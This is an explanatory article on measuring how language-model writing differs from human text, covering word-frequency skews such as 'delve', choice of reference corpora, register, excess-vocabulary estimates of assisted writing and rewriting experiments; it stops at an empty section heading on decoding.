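# Measuring how language-model text differs from human writing: words, grammar, register and tone

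## What a skew is and what has to be counted

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which produce text by predicting one word after another. Their English is grammatical and fluent but differs measurably from human writing. They use some words far more often than people do and others less often, and their grammar, formality and tone also differ. Researchers study these differences by counting features in large collections of text, partly to learn how training shapes a model's language and partly to estimate how much published writing is now written or edited by a model.

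The verb "delve" is the best-known case. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) sampled 10,000 abstracts from 2020 in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize each abstract in a couple of sentences, then write a new abstract of about 200 words from that summary. In the 9,953 resulting abstracts, "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" together occurred about 218 times per million words, compared with about once per million in PubMed abstracts from 2020.

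It is tempting to conclude that ChatGPT-3.5 used "delve" two hundred times too often. But the figure depends on the human texts as much as on the model. Adding up the rates that Juzek and Ward list for the four forms gives quite different ratios for different collections (arXiv is a repository of papers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science):

| Human texts | "Delve", all forms, per million words | ChatGPT-3.5's rate as a multiple |
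|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts, 2020 | 1.0 | 212 |
| PubMed abstracts, all years | 1.7 | 127 |
| Wikipedia articles and discussions | 2.7 | 80 |
| News texts and transcripts | 4.4 | 50 |
| arXiv abstracts, all years | 8.3 | 26 |
| PubMed abstracts, early 2024 | 28.2 | 8 |

The last row is so high because many scientists were by then writing with an assistant's help. Web text has changed in the same direction. In Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked*, the rate of 27 words and phrases typical of AI rose from 12 per 10,000 words of web text in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026.

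Word rates in model text also change from one model to the next. From the same notes, the later GPT-4o-mini produced "delve" at 42 per million, a fifth of the earlier rate, while three forms of "underscore" rose from 89 per million to more than 2,700. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from four companies rewrite 2,000 arXiv abstracts, and the newer models no longer used "delve".

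A skew is a systematic difference between the rate of a feature in model text and its rate in a stated body of human text, the reference corpus. Any claim of skew has to name the model and version, the prompt and settings, and the reference corpus. A difference that comes mostly from one document is not systematic. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, found that one version of Llama 3, a model from Meta, used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, but a single document that repeated the name 308 times accounted for most of the difference.

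### Difference, ordinary variation and cause

Discussions of "delve" often treat three questions as one: whether two bodies of text differ, whether they differ more than human texts differ from one another, and what caused the difference.

Two large collections of text will almost always differ somewhere. Juzek and Ward compared PubMed abstracts from 2020 with those from early 2024 and found that about 7,300 words had become significantly more common, including "omicron" and "metaverse". They set aside increases that scientific advances or world events explained, and kept the 50 remaining words that had risen most steeply. ChatGPT-3.5 used only 21 of these 50 more than human authors did.

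Judging the size of a difference requires a human-human baseline, which is the difference between two samples of human text. This baseline is large for "delve". The word is almost five times as frequent in arXiv abstracts as in PubMed abstracts, although abstracts written with a model's help may account for part of that. GPT-4o-mini uses "delve" about five times as often as arXiv abstracts do, so its difference from arXiv on this word is no larger than the baseline. ChatGPT-3.5 uses it 26 times as often as arXiv abstracts do, which is well above the baseline.

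*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) applies the same idea to revision. The study measured how far an essay's vocabulary moved from its first draft, on a scale where 0 means the words occur in identical proportions. When people revised their own essays, the distance centred on 0.2 to 0.3. When a small Claude model revised them, it averaged 0.476, which is hard to interpret without the human figure for comparison.

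Measuring a skew does not establish its cause. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, extended the trend of 2021 and 2022 forward and found "delves" in 28 times as many PubMed abstracts in 2024 as the trend predicted. By a similar calculation, "zika" reached 40 times its expected level in 2017 because of an epidemic. The likely cause for "delves" is that authors used assistants, but Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish this from authors picking up the word for their own writing. The count also doesn't explain why the assistants produced "delve" so often. An obvious possibility is that the word was common in the texts the model learned from, but testing this would require counts from that training corpus, and PubMed is a reference corpus.

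### From text to counts

Counting words requires deciding what a word is. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, distinguish word types, the distinct words in a text, from word instances, the running words. "The cat saw the dog" has five running words and four types. Rates use running words, and the number of running words depends on the counting rules. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, convert text to lower case and count each unbroken run of letters as a word, so "signal-to-noise" counts as three words and a formula counts as none. Other rules would give other totals, but this matters little as long as the same rules apply to the human and the model text.

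Older work used "token" for a running word, but the term now usually means the unit that a language model processes, which may be a word or only a piece of one. A rate per million of these tokens is therefore not the same as a rate per million words. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 draft, a German title of 12 words comes to 27 tokens.

The inflected forms of a word can be counted separately or grouped under their lemma, the dictionary form, so that "delves" and "delved" both count as "delve". Grouping makes lists shorter. Kobak and colleagues found 454 words with excess use in 2024, which reduce to 343 lemmas. But grouping can also hide how much of the skew is in one form. In Juzek and Ward's data, "delves" accounts for 84% of ChatGPT-3.5's uses of the lemma, and its rate is about 570 times that of PubMed across all years, against 20 times for "delve". "Delves" is the form that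 fits an opening such as "This study delves into". Both counts are therefore worth looking at.

Words with the same spelling can be different parts of speech. "Underscore" may be a verb or the name of a punctuation mark, and "showcases" may be a verb or a plural noun. A part-of-speech tagger is a program that labels each word in a text as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, based on the words around it. Taggers make mistakes, especially on unusual text, but their labels let a researcher separate such cases and count whole classes of words. Kobak and colleagues, who labelled their words by hand, found that 66% of the excess style words of 2024 were verbs. The excess words of earlier years were mostly nouns, because they named new topics.

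Raw counts from collections of different sizes are not comparable, so the usual step is to convert them into a rate per million:

rate per million = (occurrences ÷ running words) × 1,000,000

Suppose a word occurs 12 times in 400,000 words of model text and 3 times in 250,000 words of human text. The rates are 30 and 12 per million words, so their ratio is 2.5 and their difference is 18 per million. Counts this small make the result fragile. One fewer occurrence in the human sample would raise the ratio to 3.75, and one more would lower it to about 1.9. This is why researchers use significance tests and smoothing.

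Different words stand out depending on whether we compare frequencies by ratio or by difference. Kobak and colleagues illustrate this with the share of abstracts that contain a word. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 is tenfold but adds less than one abstract in a hundred, whereas a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is only a 1.2-fold increase but adds ten in a hundred. "Delves" stands out by ratio, but the word with the largest difference is "potential", which appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, though few readers would have noticed the word.

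The choice between ratios and differences can change the apparent conclusion. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) follows 20 words whose use surged after 2022. Between 2015 and 2025, their share of all words rose from 0.240% to 0.548% in arXiv abstracts and from 0.110% to 0.254% in the bodies of the papers. Both ratios are about 2.3, which suggests that the change was even. But the difference is more than twice as large in abstracts, at 3,080 extra occurrences per million words against 1,440, which suggests that the change was concentrated there.

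The share of documents that contain a word is also a different measure from the word's rate per million words. Saad and Ting point out that the share gives a 200-word abstract and a 15,000-word monograph equal weight, though the monograph has far more room for the word to occur.

### Register

In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) distinguish three sources of variation in language: dialect, which depends on who is speaking or writing; period, which depends on when; and register, which depends on the situation, such as a phone call, a news report or a journal article. They describe a corpus as a sample of a variety of language defined by all three.

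In conversation someone might say, "We moved the meeting because loads of people were off sick." An academic paper might describe the same event as "Widespread illness among participants necessitated the postponement of the meeting." The academic version replaces the verb "moved" with the noun "postponement", drops the subject "we" and uses longer words. Over thousands of sentences, choices like these produce very large differences in counts, even when no model is involved. In Juzek and Ward's figures, the word "I" occurs 215 times per million words in PubMed abstracts (some of these are presumably the numeral in "phase I trial") and about 8,000 times per million on Wikipedia, whose discussion pages are full of people arguing in the first person. The rates differ by a factor of 37, though both bodies of text are largely human.

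A comparison of model-written abstracts with human conversation would therefore mostly measure how abstracts differ from conversation. Register also affects what counts as odd. Reinhart and colleagues gave models the opening of human texts of several kinds, asked them to continue in the same style, and compared the results with the human continuations. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times. Neither word is strange in a novel, but according to the researchers, people keep such words out of certain genres, while the models also use them in news reports and academic prose.

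### How training produces an assistant

The first stage is pretraining, in which a neural network reads a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, until it predicts the next token well. It learns a probability for each possible next token. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, the system draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Its probabilities reflect the mixture of texts in its training corpus, which seldom resembles the collection a researcher uses for comparison. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while the 26.7 million PubMed abstracts that Juzek and Ward analysed contain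 only about 5.2 billion words.

A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a request. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on hundreds of thousands of questions and other instructions, each paired with a suitable response. These examples have their own vocabulary and tone, and the model's probabilities shift towards them.

In the next stage, preference learning, people compare or rate several responses to the same request, often to train a second model, the reward model, that predicts their ratings. The developers then adjust the language model so that highly rated kinds of response become more probable. If raters tend to choose answers that contain a certain word, even without noticing it, the word's probability can rise. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) covers this stage together with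 a newer one, in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as checking a mathematical answer. A model that has gone through this further training is called a tuned model.

Two more things influence the text when somebody uses the finished model. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request. Juzek and Ward gave GPT-4o-mini the system prompt "You are a world-leading scientist", but replacing it with "You are a helpful assistant" made no noticeable difference in a check on 500 abstracts for each role. The other is decoding, the rule for choosing words from the model's probabilities. Its best-known setting is the temperature, *T*. The system raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With *T* = 0.5, the four probabilities above become 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, so "that" is about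 a quarter as frequent as before, even though the model and context are the same. Truncation goes further and removes unlikely words altogether.

Each of these steps can change word frequencies, and word counts from the final text show their combined effect. Attributing the effect to one step requires comparing models that differ in that step.

### Measuring a collection and judging a single text

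A skew is a property of many texts taken together, and it seldom shows who wrote any one of them. ChatGPT-3.5 used a form of "delve" 218 times per million words, which is fewer than one use per twenty abstracts of the length Juzek and Ward requested. Most of its abstracts therefore did not contain the word, and some human authors were using it long before 2022. The excess of abstracts containing "potential" suggests that at least 5.2% of the 2024 abstracts went through a model, but nothing distinguishes the extra abstracts from those that would have contained the word anyway. Kobak and colleagues state that their analysis cannot identify individual abstracts. Saad and Ting estimate that 54% of the astronomy papers of 2025 had a model's assistance, and they also describe this figure as a property of the population.

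Detectors, programs that classify single texts, can do well under favourable conditions. Using 66 grammatical and lexical features and passages of roughly 500 words, Reinhart and colleagues typically distinguished human text from one known model's text with 93% to 98% accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when they tested scientific abstracts and a different model. Geng and colleagues' classifiers, which had to choose among several models as well as human authors, labelled about 20% or more of real abstracts as model text.

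An error rate of that size is tolerable when estimating the share of model-written text in a collection, if the rate is known. Suppose a detector flags 20% of human abstracts and 90% of model-written ones, and it flags 41% of some collection. The share of model-written abstracts is then (0.41 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or 30%. That estimate is sound even though people wrote about a third of the flagged abstracts (14 of every 41).

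## Choosing the human texts to compare with

Whether a text counts as formal depends on which texts it is compared with. In an invented example, an AI assistant writes tenants a 250-word letter about a two-day interruption to the heating. The letter contains ten abstract nouns, such as "interruption" and "maintenance", or 40 per thousand words. It looks more than three times as formal as human writing if the comparison is with emails between neighbours, which contain 12 per thousand, but ordinary if the comparison is with letters from housing offices, which contain 38. Both comparisons are correct, but the second is more useful because it holds the task constant.

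*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) cites an analysis of abstracts from many fields. Before assistants were available, business researchers already used the supposed signs of model writing more than researchers in most other fields did afterwards. The same model-written abstract could therefore look overwritten beside papers from those other fields but restrained beside business papers.

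### Register

The human texts should serve the same purpose as the model texts. A list of marker words from one register may not work in another. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), Juzek had GPT-4.1 continue news texts, listed the lemmas it used more often than the human writers did, and tracked them in news from 2020–21 to 2023–24. The lemmas became more common in 26 languages, but in Korean they fell by 22% relative to other words.

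*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) found a steep rise in some scholarly verbs. Among 398,296 abstracts, *sisahada* ("suggest" or "imply") appeared in 21.4% of those from 2026, compared with the 5.3% expected from its earlier trend. Lee thinks this result and the one from news reports can both be right. News reports rarely use the scholarly verbs that rose in abstracts, so a word list drawn from news misses them. The news data also ended in 2024, and the rise in abstracts began only in the second half of that year.

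The texts should also match in length, since a longer text is more likely to contain any given word. Lee's first model-written abstracts were between 313 and 509 characters long, compared with about 690 for real ones, so Lee added a set that matched the real abstracts in length.

### Date

Many studies take their human texts from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few people had a capable writing assistant until then, so researchers do not have to check who or what wrote each text. However, *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) points out that even before then, spell checkers and grammar correctors could remove some of the errors typical of second-language writers.

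The drawback of the cut-off is that topics and usage change over time. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compares papers on natural language processing from before and after ChatGPT. Of the 71,993 words in the shared vocabulary, 13% had changed significantly in frequency. To find out how much of this came from new topics, the study also compared the earlier papers with a language model's paraphrases of them. A paraphrase keeps the topic and changes the wording, so a word that also becomes more frequent in the paraphrases has probably risen because of style. The study found changes in both topic and style in the published papers.

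Comparing a 2026 model with papers from 2021 raises the same problem. The model may use "agent" far more often than those papers do, but human authors in 2026 probably do too.

Words that a model seems to underuse need similar caution. "Important" has become less common in PubMed abstracts, but *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English* (2025) finds that the declining words as a group look more like ordinary language change than the rising ones do. A model that uses "important" less often than abstracts from 2015 may only reflect newer usage. In Lee's Korean data, by contrast, plain expressions such as *araboda* ("look into") fell to about a quarter of their expected rate, and the models Lee tested hardly produced them. A word's decline in published text is therefore weak evidence that models underuse it until someone also counts the word in model text.

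Using only texts from the last year or two before the cut-off reduces the drift, but in biomedicine those were pandemic years, which had their own vocabulary. Older texts are also likely to be in the models' training corpora, which matters when tracing a skew to its cause.

### Writers

A model's essay will usually look more polished beside coursework than beside the work of experienced authors. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a study by Mak and Walasek of 4,820 student reports from 2016 to 2025. After ChatGPT appeared, the reports' vocabulary and formality shifted and their tone became more positive. Several of the same changes appeared when a GPT model rewrote reports from before ChatGPT. Comparing model text with journal articles instead of student reports might show different changes.

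The comparison can also depend on whether the human writers are native speakers of English. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tracked marker words in papers from different countries. Before 2023, these words were much less common in papers from countries where most people are not native speakers of English. By 2025, the two groups of countries used them at almost the same rate. The same model text would therefore differ more in its use of these words from older Chinese or South Korean papers than from older British ones. If a reference corpus pools all countries, the result depends on how many papers come from each.

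The national variety of English in the human texts also matters. Training corpora lean heavily towards Standard American English, and *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* suggests that an assistant revising a second-language writer's text therefore moves it towards American norms. If researchers compare a model's output with British texts, "color" and "center" could appear among the model's most overused words, an accurate but uninteresting result. They can avoid this by choosing American texts or by merging the spellings before counting.

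### Editing and house style

Published prose has usually been through an editor, whose rules affect the counts. For The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026), journalists gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok summaries of the newspaper's articles and asked them to write full versions without consulting the web. The human and model texts together contained 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words.

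The models' most overused word was "and". They also overused words such as "significant", "increasingly" and "consequences", along with nouns made from verbs, such as "expansion". Their sentences were longer.

The Economist's journalists chose their own articles for the comparison partly because the style is distinctive. This also weakens the comparison, because if models use a feature more than The Economist does, either the models overuse it or The Economist avoids it. For example, the article finds that models use more Latinate words, but it also quotes with approval George Orwell's attack on "pretentious diction". If the newspaper edits by his standard, a lot of other prose will look Latinate next to it too.

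To separate the models' habits from their own, the journalists also compared the model texts with journalism from CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post, and with excerpts from hit novels published between 1950 and 2022. If a model's rate is above The Economist's but close to the other outlets', the difference is probably due to house style, but one newspaper's rules cannot explain a rate above all of them. The em-dash results show why several comparisons help, since only Claude used more em-dashes than human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer than any other writer in the study.

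The check still leaves problems, because all three outlets are American and novels belong to another register. Some differences also come from the task. The models used fewer commas and semicolons than people and hardly any parentheses, which the article attributes partly to their not quoting experts. A model working from a summary cannot interview experts as a reporter can. Removing quotations from the human articles before counting would make the comparison fairer, and a different prompt might too.

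### Excess vocabulary

A fixed set of older texts goes out of date, but researchers can project its word frequencies forward, as the excess-vocabulary method does. This method produced the figure of 28 times for "delves" in the previous section. Kobak and colleagues took the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compared deaths during the Covid pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

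They began with 15.1 million English-language PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and calculated what share of each year's abstracts contained each word. For each of 26,657 reasonably common words, they drew a straight line through the shares for 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024. They left out 2023 because assistants might already have affected it. The excess is the observed 2024 share minus the projected share.

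Suppose 2.0% of abstracts contained a word in 2021 and 2.1% in 2022. Extending that trend gives 2.3% in 2024. If the observed share that year is 5.3%, the excess is 3 percentage points. If language models alone caused the excess, a model wrote or revised at least 3% of the abstracts. The true share is probably higher, since a model can revise an abstract without adding that word.

Combining words raises the lower bound, because an abstract then counts if it contains any of them. Kobak and colleagues identified 379 style words with excess use in 2024. A set of 291 rarer ones gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "across", gave 13.4 points. The average, 13.5%, is their lower bound on the share of 2024 abstracts that were processed with a language model. By the same calculation, four Covid-related words together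 had an excess of 6.9 points in 2021.

The result depends on the base period. With only two base years, a small fluctuation has a large effect on the projection. If the word in the example had reached 2.2% in 2022, the projection for 2024 would be 2.6% instead of 2.3%. Holzwarth and colleagues fit their line to 2018–2022, and *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) uses 2010–2022. A longer period smooths out fluctuations, but it requires assuming that the word's frequency followed a single straight line throughout.

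The excess also understates model use because some of the assisted abstracts would have contained the word anyway. Holzwarth and colleagues correct for part of this. Let β be the share of documents written with a model's help, *h* the share of human documents that contain the word, and *m* the share of assisted documents that contain it. The observed share, *o*, is a mixture of the two:

*o* = (1 − β)*h* + β*m*, and therefore β = (*o* − *h*) ÷ (*m* − *h*)

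The previous section used the same formula to correct the detector's counts, and here a marker word replaces the detector. *m* is unknown but cannot exceed 1, so β must be at least (*o* − *h*) ÷ (1 − *h*). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against a projected 33%. The simple excess is 17 percentage points, while the formula shows that β is at least 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25%.

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the formula to 1.19 million papers from PubMed Central, an archive of full-text articles. They tried sets of marker words of different sizes, discarded those with large standard errors, and kept the one that gave the highest bound. With enough words in the set, nearly every assisted paper should contain at least one, making *m* close to 1. They therefore treat the bound as an estimate of β. On simulated data, the estimate came within 2 percentage points of the true share.

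By this method, 89% of the papers from December 2025 contained signs of a model's help. A paper counts if any part of it does, so the figure does not mean that models wrote 89% of the text. Holzwarth and colleagues repeated the analysis on random passages of 255 words, the median length of an abstract:

| Part of the paper | Estimate for the whole part, December 2025 | Estimate for 255-word passages |
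|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 89% | 40% |

The estimate for the full paper falls by more than half when the passages are short, so two studies of the same papers could report 40% and 89% just because their passages differed in length.

### Does the excess measure how many texts a model helped to write?

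Lee reports an objection from Topaz and Bahl, who argue that a change in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how common model use is. They add that researchers should not use it to draw conclusions about what determines model use. Calibrating the measure would require checking the word counts against papers whose authors' use of models is known.

Kobak and colleagues found lower bounds on assistant use of about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Word counts alone cannot show whether authors in the second group use assistants more or whether, as Kobak and colleagues suggest is possible, native English speakers use them just as often but are better at noticing and deleting the conspicuous words.

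Estimates also vary with the method. For biomedical abstracts from 2024, the simple excess gives 13.5% and the method of Holzwarth and colleagues gives 31%, though from different databases. Another approach measures word frequencies in sample texts by people and by models, and finds the mixture that best matches published papers. Using this approach, Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers by September 2024, and up to 9% of papers in mathematics and in the Nature journals. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, two studies that applied it to the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated 18% and 35%. The two studies generated their model texts with different prompts and models.

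One possible error that can be tested is that the projection produces an excess even when no models are involved. Lee checked for this by projecting the trend from earlier years onto years before ChatGPT and measuring the excess. It was between 0.1 and 2.2 points for the most affected single word, and between −0.8 and 2.9 points for sets of words. For 2026, the corresponding figures were 16.1 and 33.0 points.

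Early in the work, such a test had also exposed a fault in the corpus. Changes in the mix of journals and in the headings inside abstracts had produced an apparent 30-fold excess in a year before ChatGPT existed, so Lee corrected for both. (AI agents wrote the code and the English text of this working paper under Lee's direction, but the code and frequency tables are public.)

Gray tested for a different error, caused by changes in database coverage. The study counts articles in Dimensions, a database that makes the full text of many papers searchable. If Dimensions had started to cover more full texts, almost any word would seem to spread. Gray projected the use of each group of words by assuming that its fastest yearly growth before 2023 continued for two more years. In 2024, articles with at least two of eight marker words, such as "crucial" and "pivotal", exceeded this projection by about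 731,000, or 12.2% of all articles. The surplus was 0.6% for "red", "blue" and "yellow", which neither assistants nor research trends should affect. Wider coverage therefore explains little of the rise in marker words.

These checks answer only part of the objection. They are good evidence that the excess is real and recent, but they cannot show how many assisted papers the method would find, because a year before ChatGPT contains almost none. Measuring that requires texts for which we know whether a model helped. *Lexical Diffusion*, a study of articles in one ophthalmology journal, compares authors who disclosed a model's help with authors who did not. The discussion sections of the first group had a higher density of marker words, while ordinary academic words showed no detectable difference. This confirms that marker words are more common in assisted writing, but it does not give a rate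 for converting their density into a share of assisted papers, partly because some authors use assistants without saying so.

Lee tried to convert marker-word counts into a share of assisted abstracts by counting the words in abstracts that models had written or revised. If models drafted the Korean abstracts of 2026 from scratch, the estimated share is 77% to 97%. If models rewrote authors' drafts, it is 66% to 90%, based on two prominent words. Light polishing could not produce the observed counts even if every abstract had received it. Lee accepts Topaz and Bahl's point and gives the lower bound of 33% as the main result. Even that figure may partly reflect changes in subject matter. When Lee kept only the words that three language models all classified as matters of style, the excess fell to 14.7 points.

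The higher estimates are also more sensitive to errors in the projection. When Lee rebuilt the method of Holzwarth and colleagues for Korean, one of the word sets it selected had words so common that the projection already put 94% of abstracts as containing at least one of them anyway. An error of one percentage point in that projection would move the estimate by about three percentage points.

### Human texts written since 2022

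Recent texts would avoid the problem of an outdated corpus, but it is hard to be sure that people wrote them unaided. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used a detector on a sample of 490,000 English-language web pages collected between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages had significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, so the 35% figure may not hold for undated pages.

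Some parts of the web appear to contain less model-written text than others. In samples from early 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of pages on .com addresses and 4.6% on .org, but only about 1% on .edu and .gov. It also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so most of the flagged .edu and .gov pages may be false alarms. But many .edu and .gov pages could be old, in which case they are no better for comparison than any other pre-2022 corpus.

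Removing the pages that a detector flags does not fully solve the problem, because the detector also flags some human texts that resemble model output. Removing those texts makes the human sample less like model output than human writing actually is, so the measured skew is too large. Leaving in pages written with a model's help makes the measured skew too small.

The size and timing of that effect differ by feature. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Pew Research Center found that em-dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026, commas before the last item of a list rose from 34 to 56, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. Nearly all of the rise in AI vocabulary had happened by early 2024, when em-dashes were still slightly below their starting level. A reference corpus of web text from 2024 would therefore reduce a model's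 measured skew in vocabulary much more than in em-dashes.

Even text that people certainly produced themselves may have changed. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines podcasts for marker words. Its July 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of conversation. To exclude people reading from a script, the researchers trained a classifier that recognizes spontaneous speech with about 90% accuracy.

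They then estimated how common each marker word would have been without ChatGPT. For "delve", they found a weighted combination of other words that had followed the same trend before November 2022, and used its later trend as the forecast. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the forecast. The share was 32% above the forecast in education podcasts and 31% above in business, though the evidence for education was weaker, and it fell slightly in sports. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by more than would be likely by chance.

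The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", assigned at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. This shows that people pick up a chatbot's words, at least for a few minutes and for everyday vocabulary. It is less certain that the podcast speakers learned "delve" this way, since they could also have read it in articles or heard it from colleagues.

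The rise in speech is much smaller than the rise of "delves" in PubMed abstracts. This supports Holzwarth and colleagues' view that most of the excess in papers comes from direct use of assistants, although speech and abstracts are very different registers.

People have also begun to avoid some words associated with ChatGPT. In podcasts, use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the forecast, by 15% in science and technology and by 30% in business, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high. In academic papers, usage trends for several well-known marker words changed in March and April 2024, when studies were publicizing them. An author who deletes "delve" because it sounds like ChatGPT lowers the human rate and so increases a model's measured skew.

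Researchers can compare a model's text with two human collections, one from before the cut-off and one of recent texts written under supervision, such as examination essays. If the model's text differs from both in similar ways, the age of the older texts is unlikely to explain the difference. Comparing the two human collections with each other also provides a baseline for how much human usage has changed.

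## Producing model text that can be compared

Suppose a researcher has collected 500 letters from housing offices to tenants and wants a model's version of each. The researcher can give the model the first half of a letter and ask it to continue, or give it only the facts, such as the date and cause of a heating outage. The researcher can also send the sort of request an office worker would type, or ask the model to improve a worker's draft. These four designs give the model different amounts of information about how housing offices write, so the same model's text can differ from the human letters in different ways depending on the design.

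### Continuation, metadata and ordinary requests

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, used continuation on a large scale. Their English material was BE21, a corpus of 500 samples of British English in many genres. They used the first 500 words of each sample as the prompt and kept the rest, about 1,500 words, as the human reference. They instructed models to continue "in the same manner and style". Without such an instruction, tuned models tended to summarize the text or answer questions about it, while base models needed only the text.

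Continuation shows the model an example of the target style, so it measures how the model's text still differs from human writing after that example. If a model drops first-person pronouns after 500 words of chatty memoir, it probably hasn't misunderstood the genre. Continuation is also the natural choice for comparing a base model with its tuned version, since both can continue text.

When the prompt contains metadata, such as a title or a summary, the model has to infer the style. The Economist's journalists used this design when they had assistants write articles from summaries. The resulting skew combines the model's habits with its wrong guesses about the genre. A model that writes a news story like a press release, for instance, may do better when it is given an example. One way to separate the two is to run the task with and without examples, as *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*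 (2026) does. If the skew shrinks when the prompt includes examples, part of it came from a wrong guess.

The model can also copy words from the metadata. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote both the summaries and the abstracts, so a word it favoured could appear in a summary and then be copied into the abstract. A plain list of facts would reduce this problem but give the model less material.

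Ordinary requests show what users receive. For *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), 240 people and four versions of ChatGPT answered the same essay question from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The researchers did not change the temperature setting and told the models to answer in prose. The models' essays resemble what a teacher would receive if students pasted the question into a chatbot, but they cover only one question. The essays also differed in length. The question asked for at least 250 words, and people averaged 273 while the models averaged 466.

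Another option is to let people use an assistant as they like. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* includes an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Essays by those who relied on it heavily had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays by people without access. However, 12 of the 55 refused to let the model write any of their essay. Participants chose how much to rely on it, so the heavy users may have written differently from the others even without it.

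### Rewriting a human draft

Having a model rewrite a human text gives the closest match in content, because the model starts from the author's topic and argument. The main experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Claude model, with five different instructions, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

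People revising their own essays typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. Models told simply to revise the essay cut pronouns by about 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%. GPT-5-mini also increased nouns by 27%. The changes were nearly as large for what the study calls minimal edits, with pronouns down 31% to 56% and adjectives up 40% to 87%.

The study describes minimal edits as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt in its appendix reads "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." That is a request for a new version of similar length, and that is what the models produced. These "minimal" revisions averaged 0.57 to 0.62 on the vocabulary scale from the first section, even further from the drafts than Claude's ordinary revisions.

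A different instruction, to revise for grammar, was closer to a request for light editing. The researchers measured how far the essays moved in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Without the expert's comments, grammar revisions by Gemini and GPT-5-mini moved the essays by 0.04 and 0.05, compared with 0.35 and 0.24 for their "minimal" revisions. So the experiment is good evidence that models change a writer's grammar heavily when they rewrite, but weak evidence that they do so when asked for as few changes as possible.

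Giving a model several different instructions helps to separate its habits from the effects of a particular request. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) had GPT-3.5 rephrase texts, make them clearer, shorten them or make them more formal, and paired every rewrite with its original. A loss of pronouns is unsurprising after a request for formality, but if it also follows a request for clarity, it is more likely to be the model's habit.

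Results from one design may not carry over to another. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, model paraphrases of scientific papers had more commas, fewer brackets and fewer stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") than the originals. In The Economist's experiment, models wrote news articles from summaries, and their text had fewer commas than human text. Either the task or the register could explain the disagreement.

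### How decoding can create a skew

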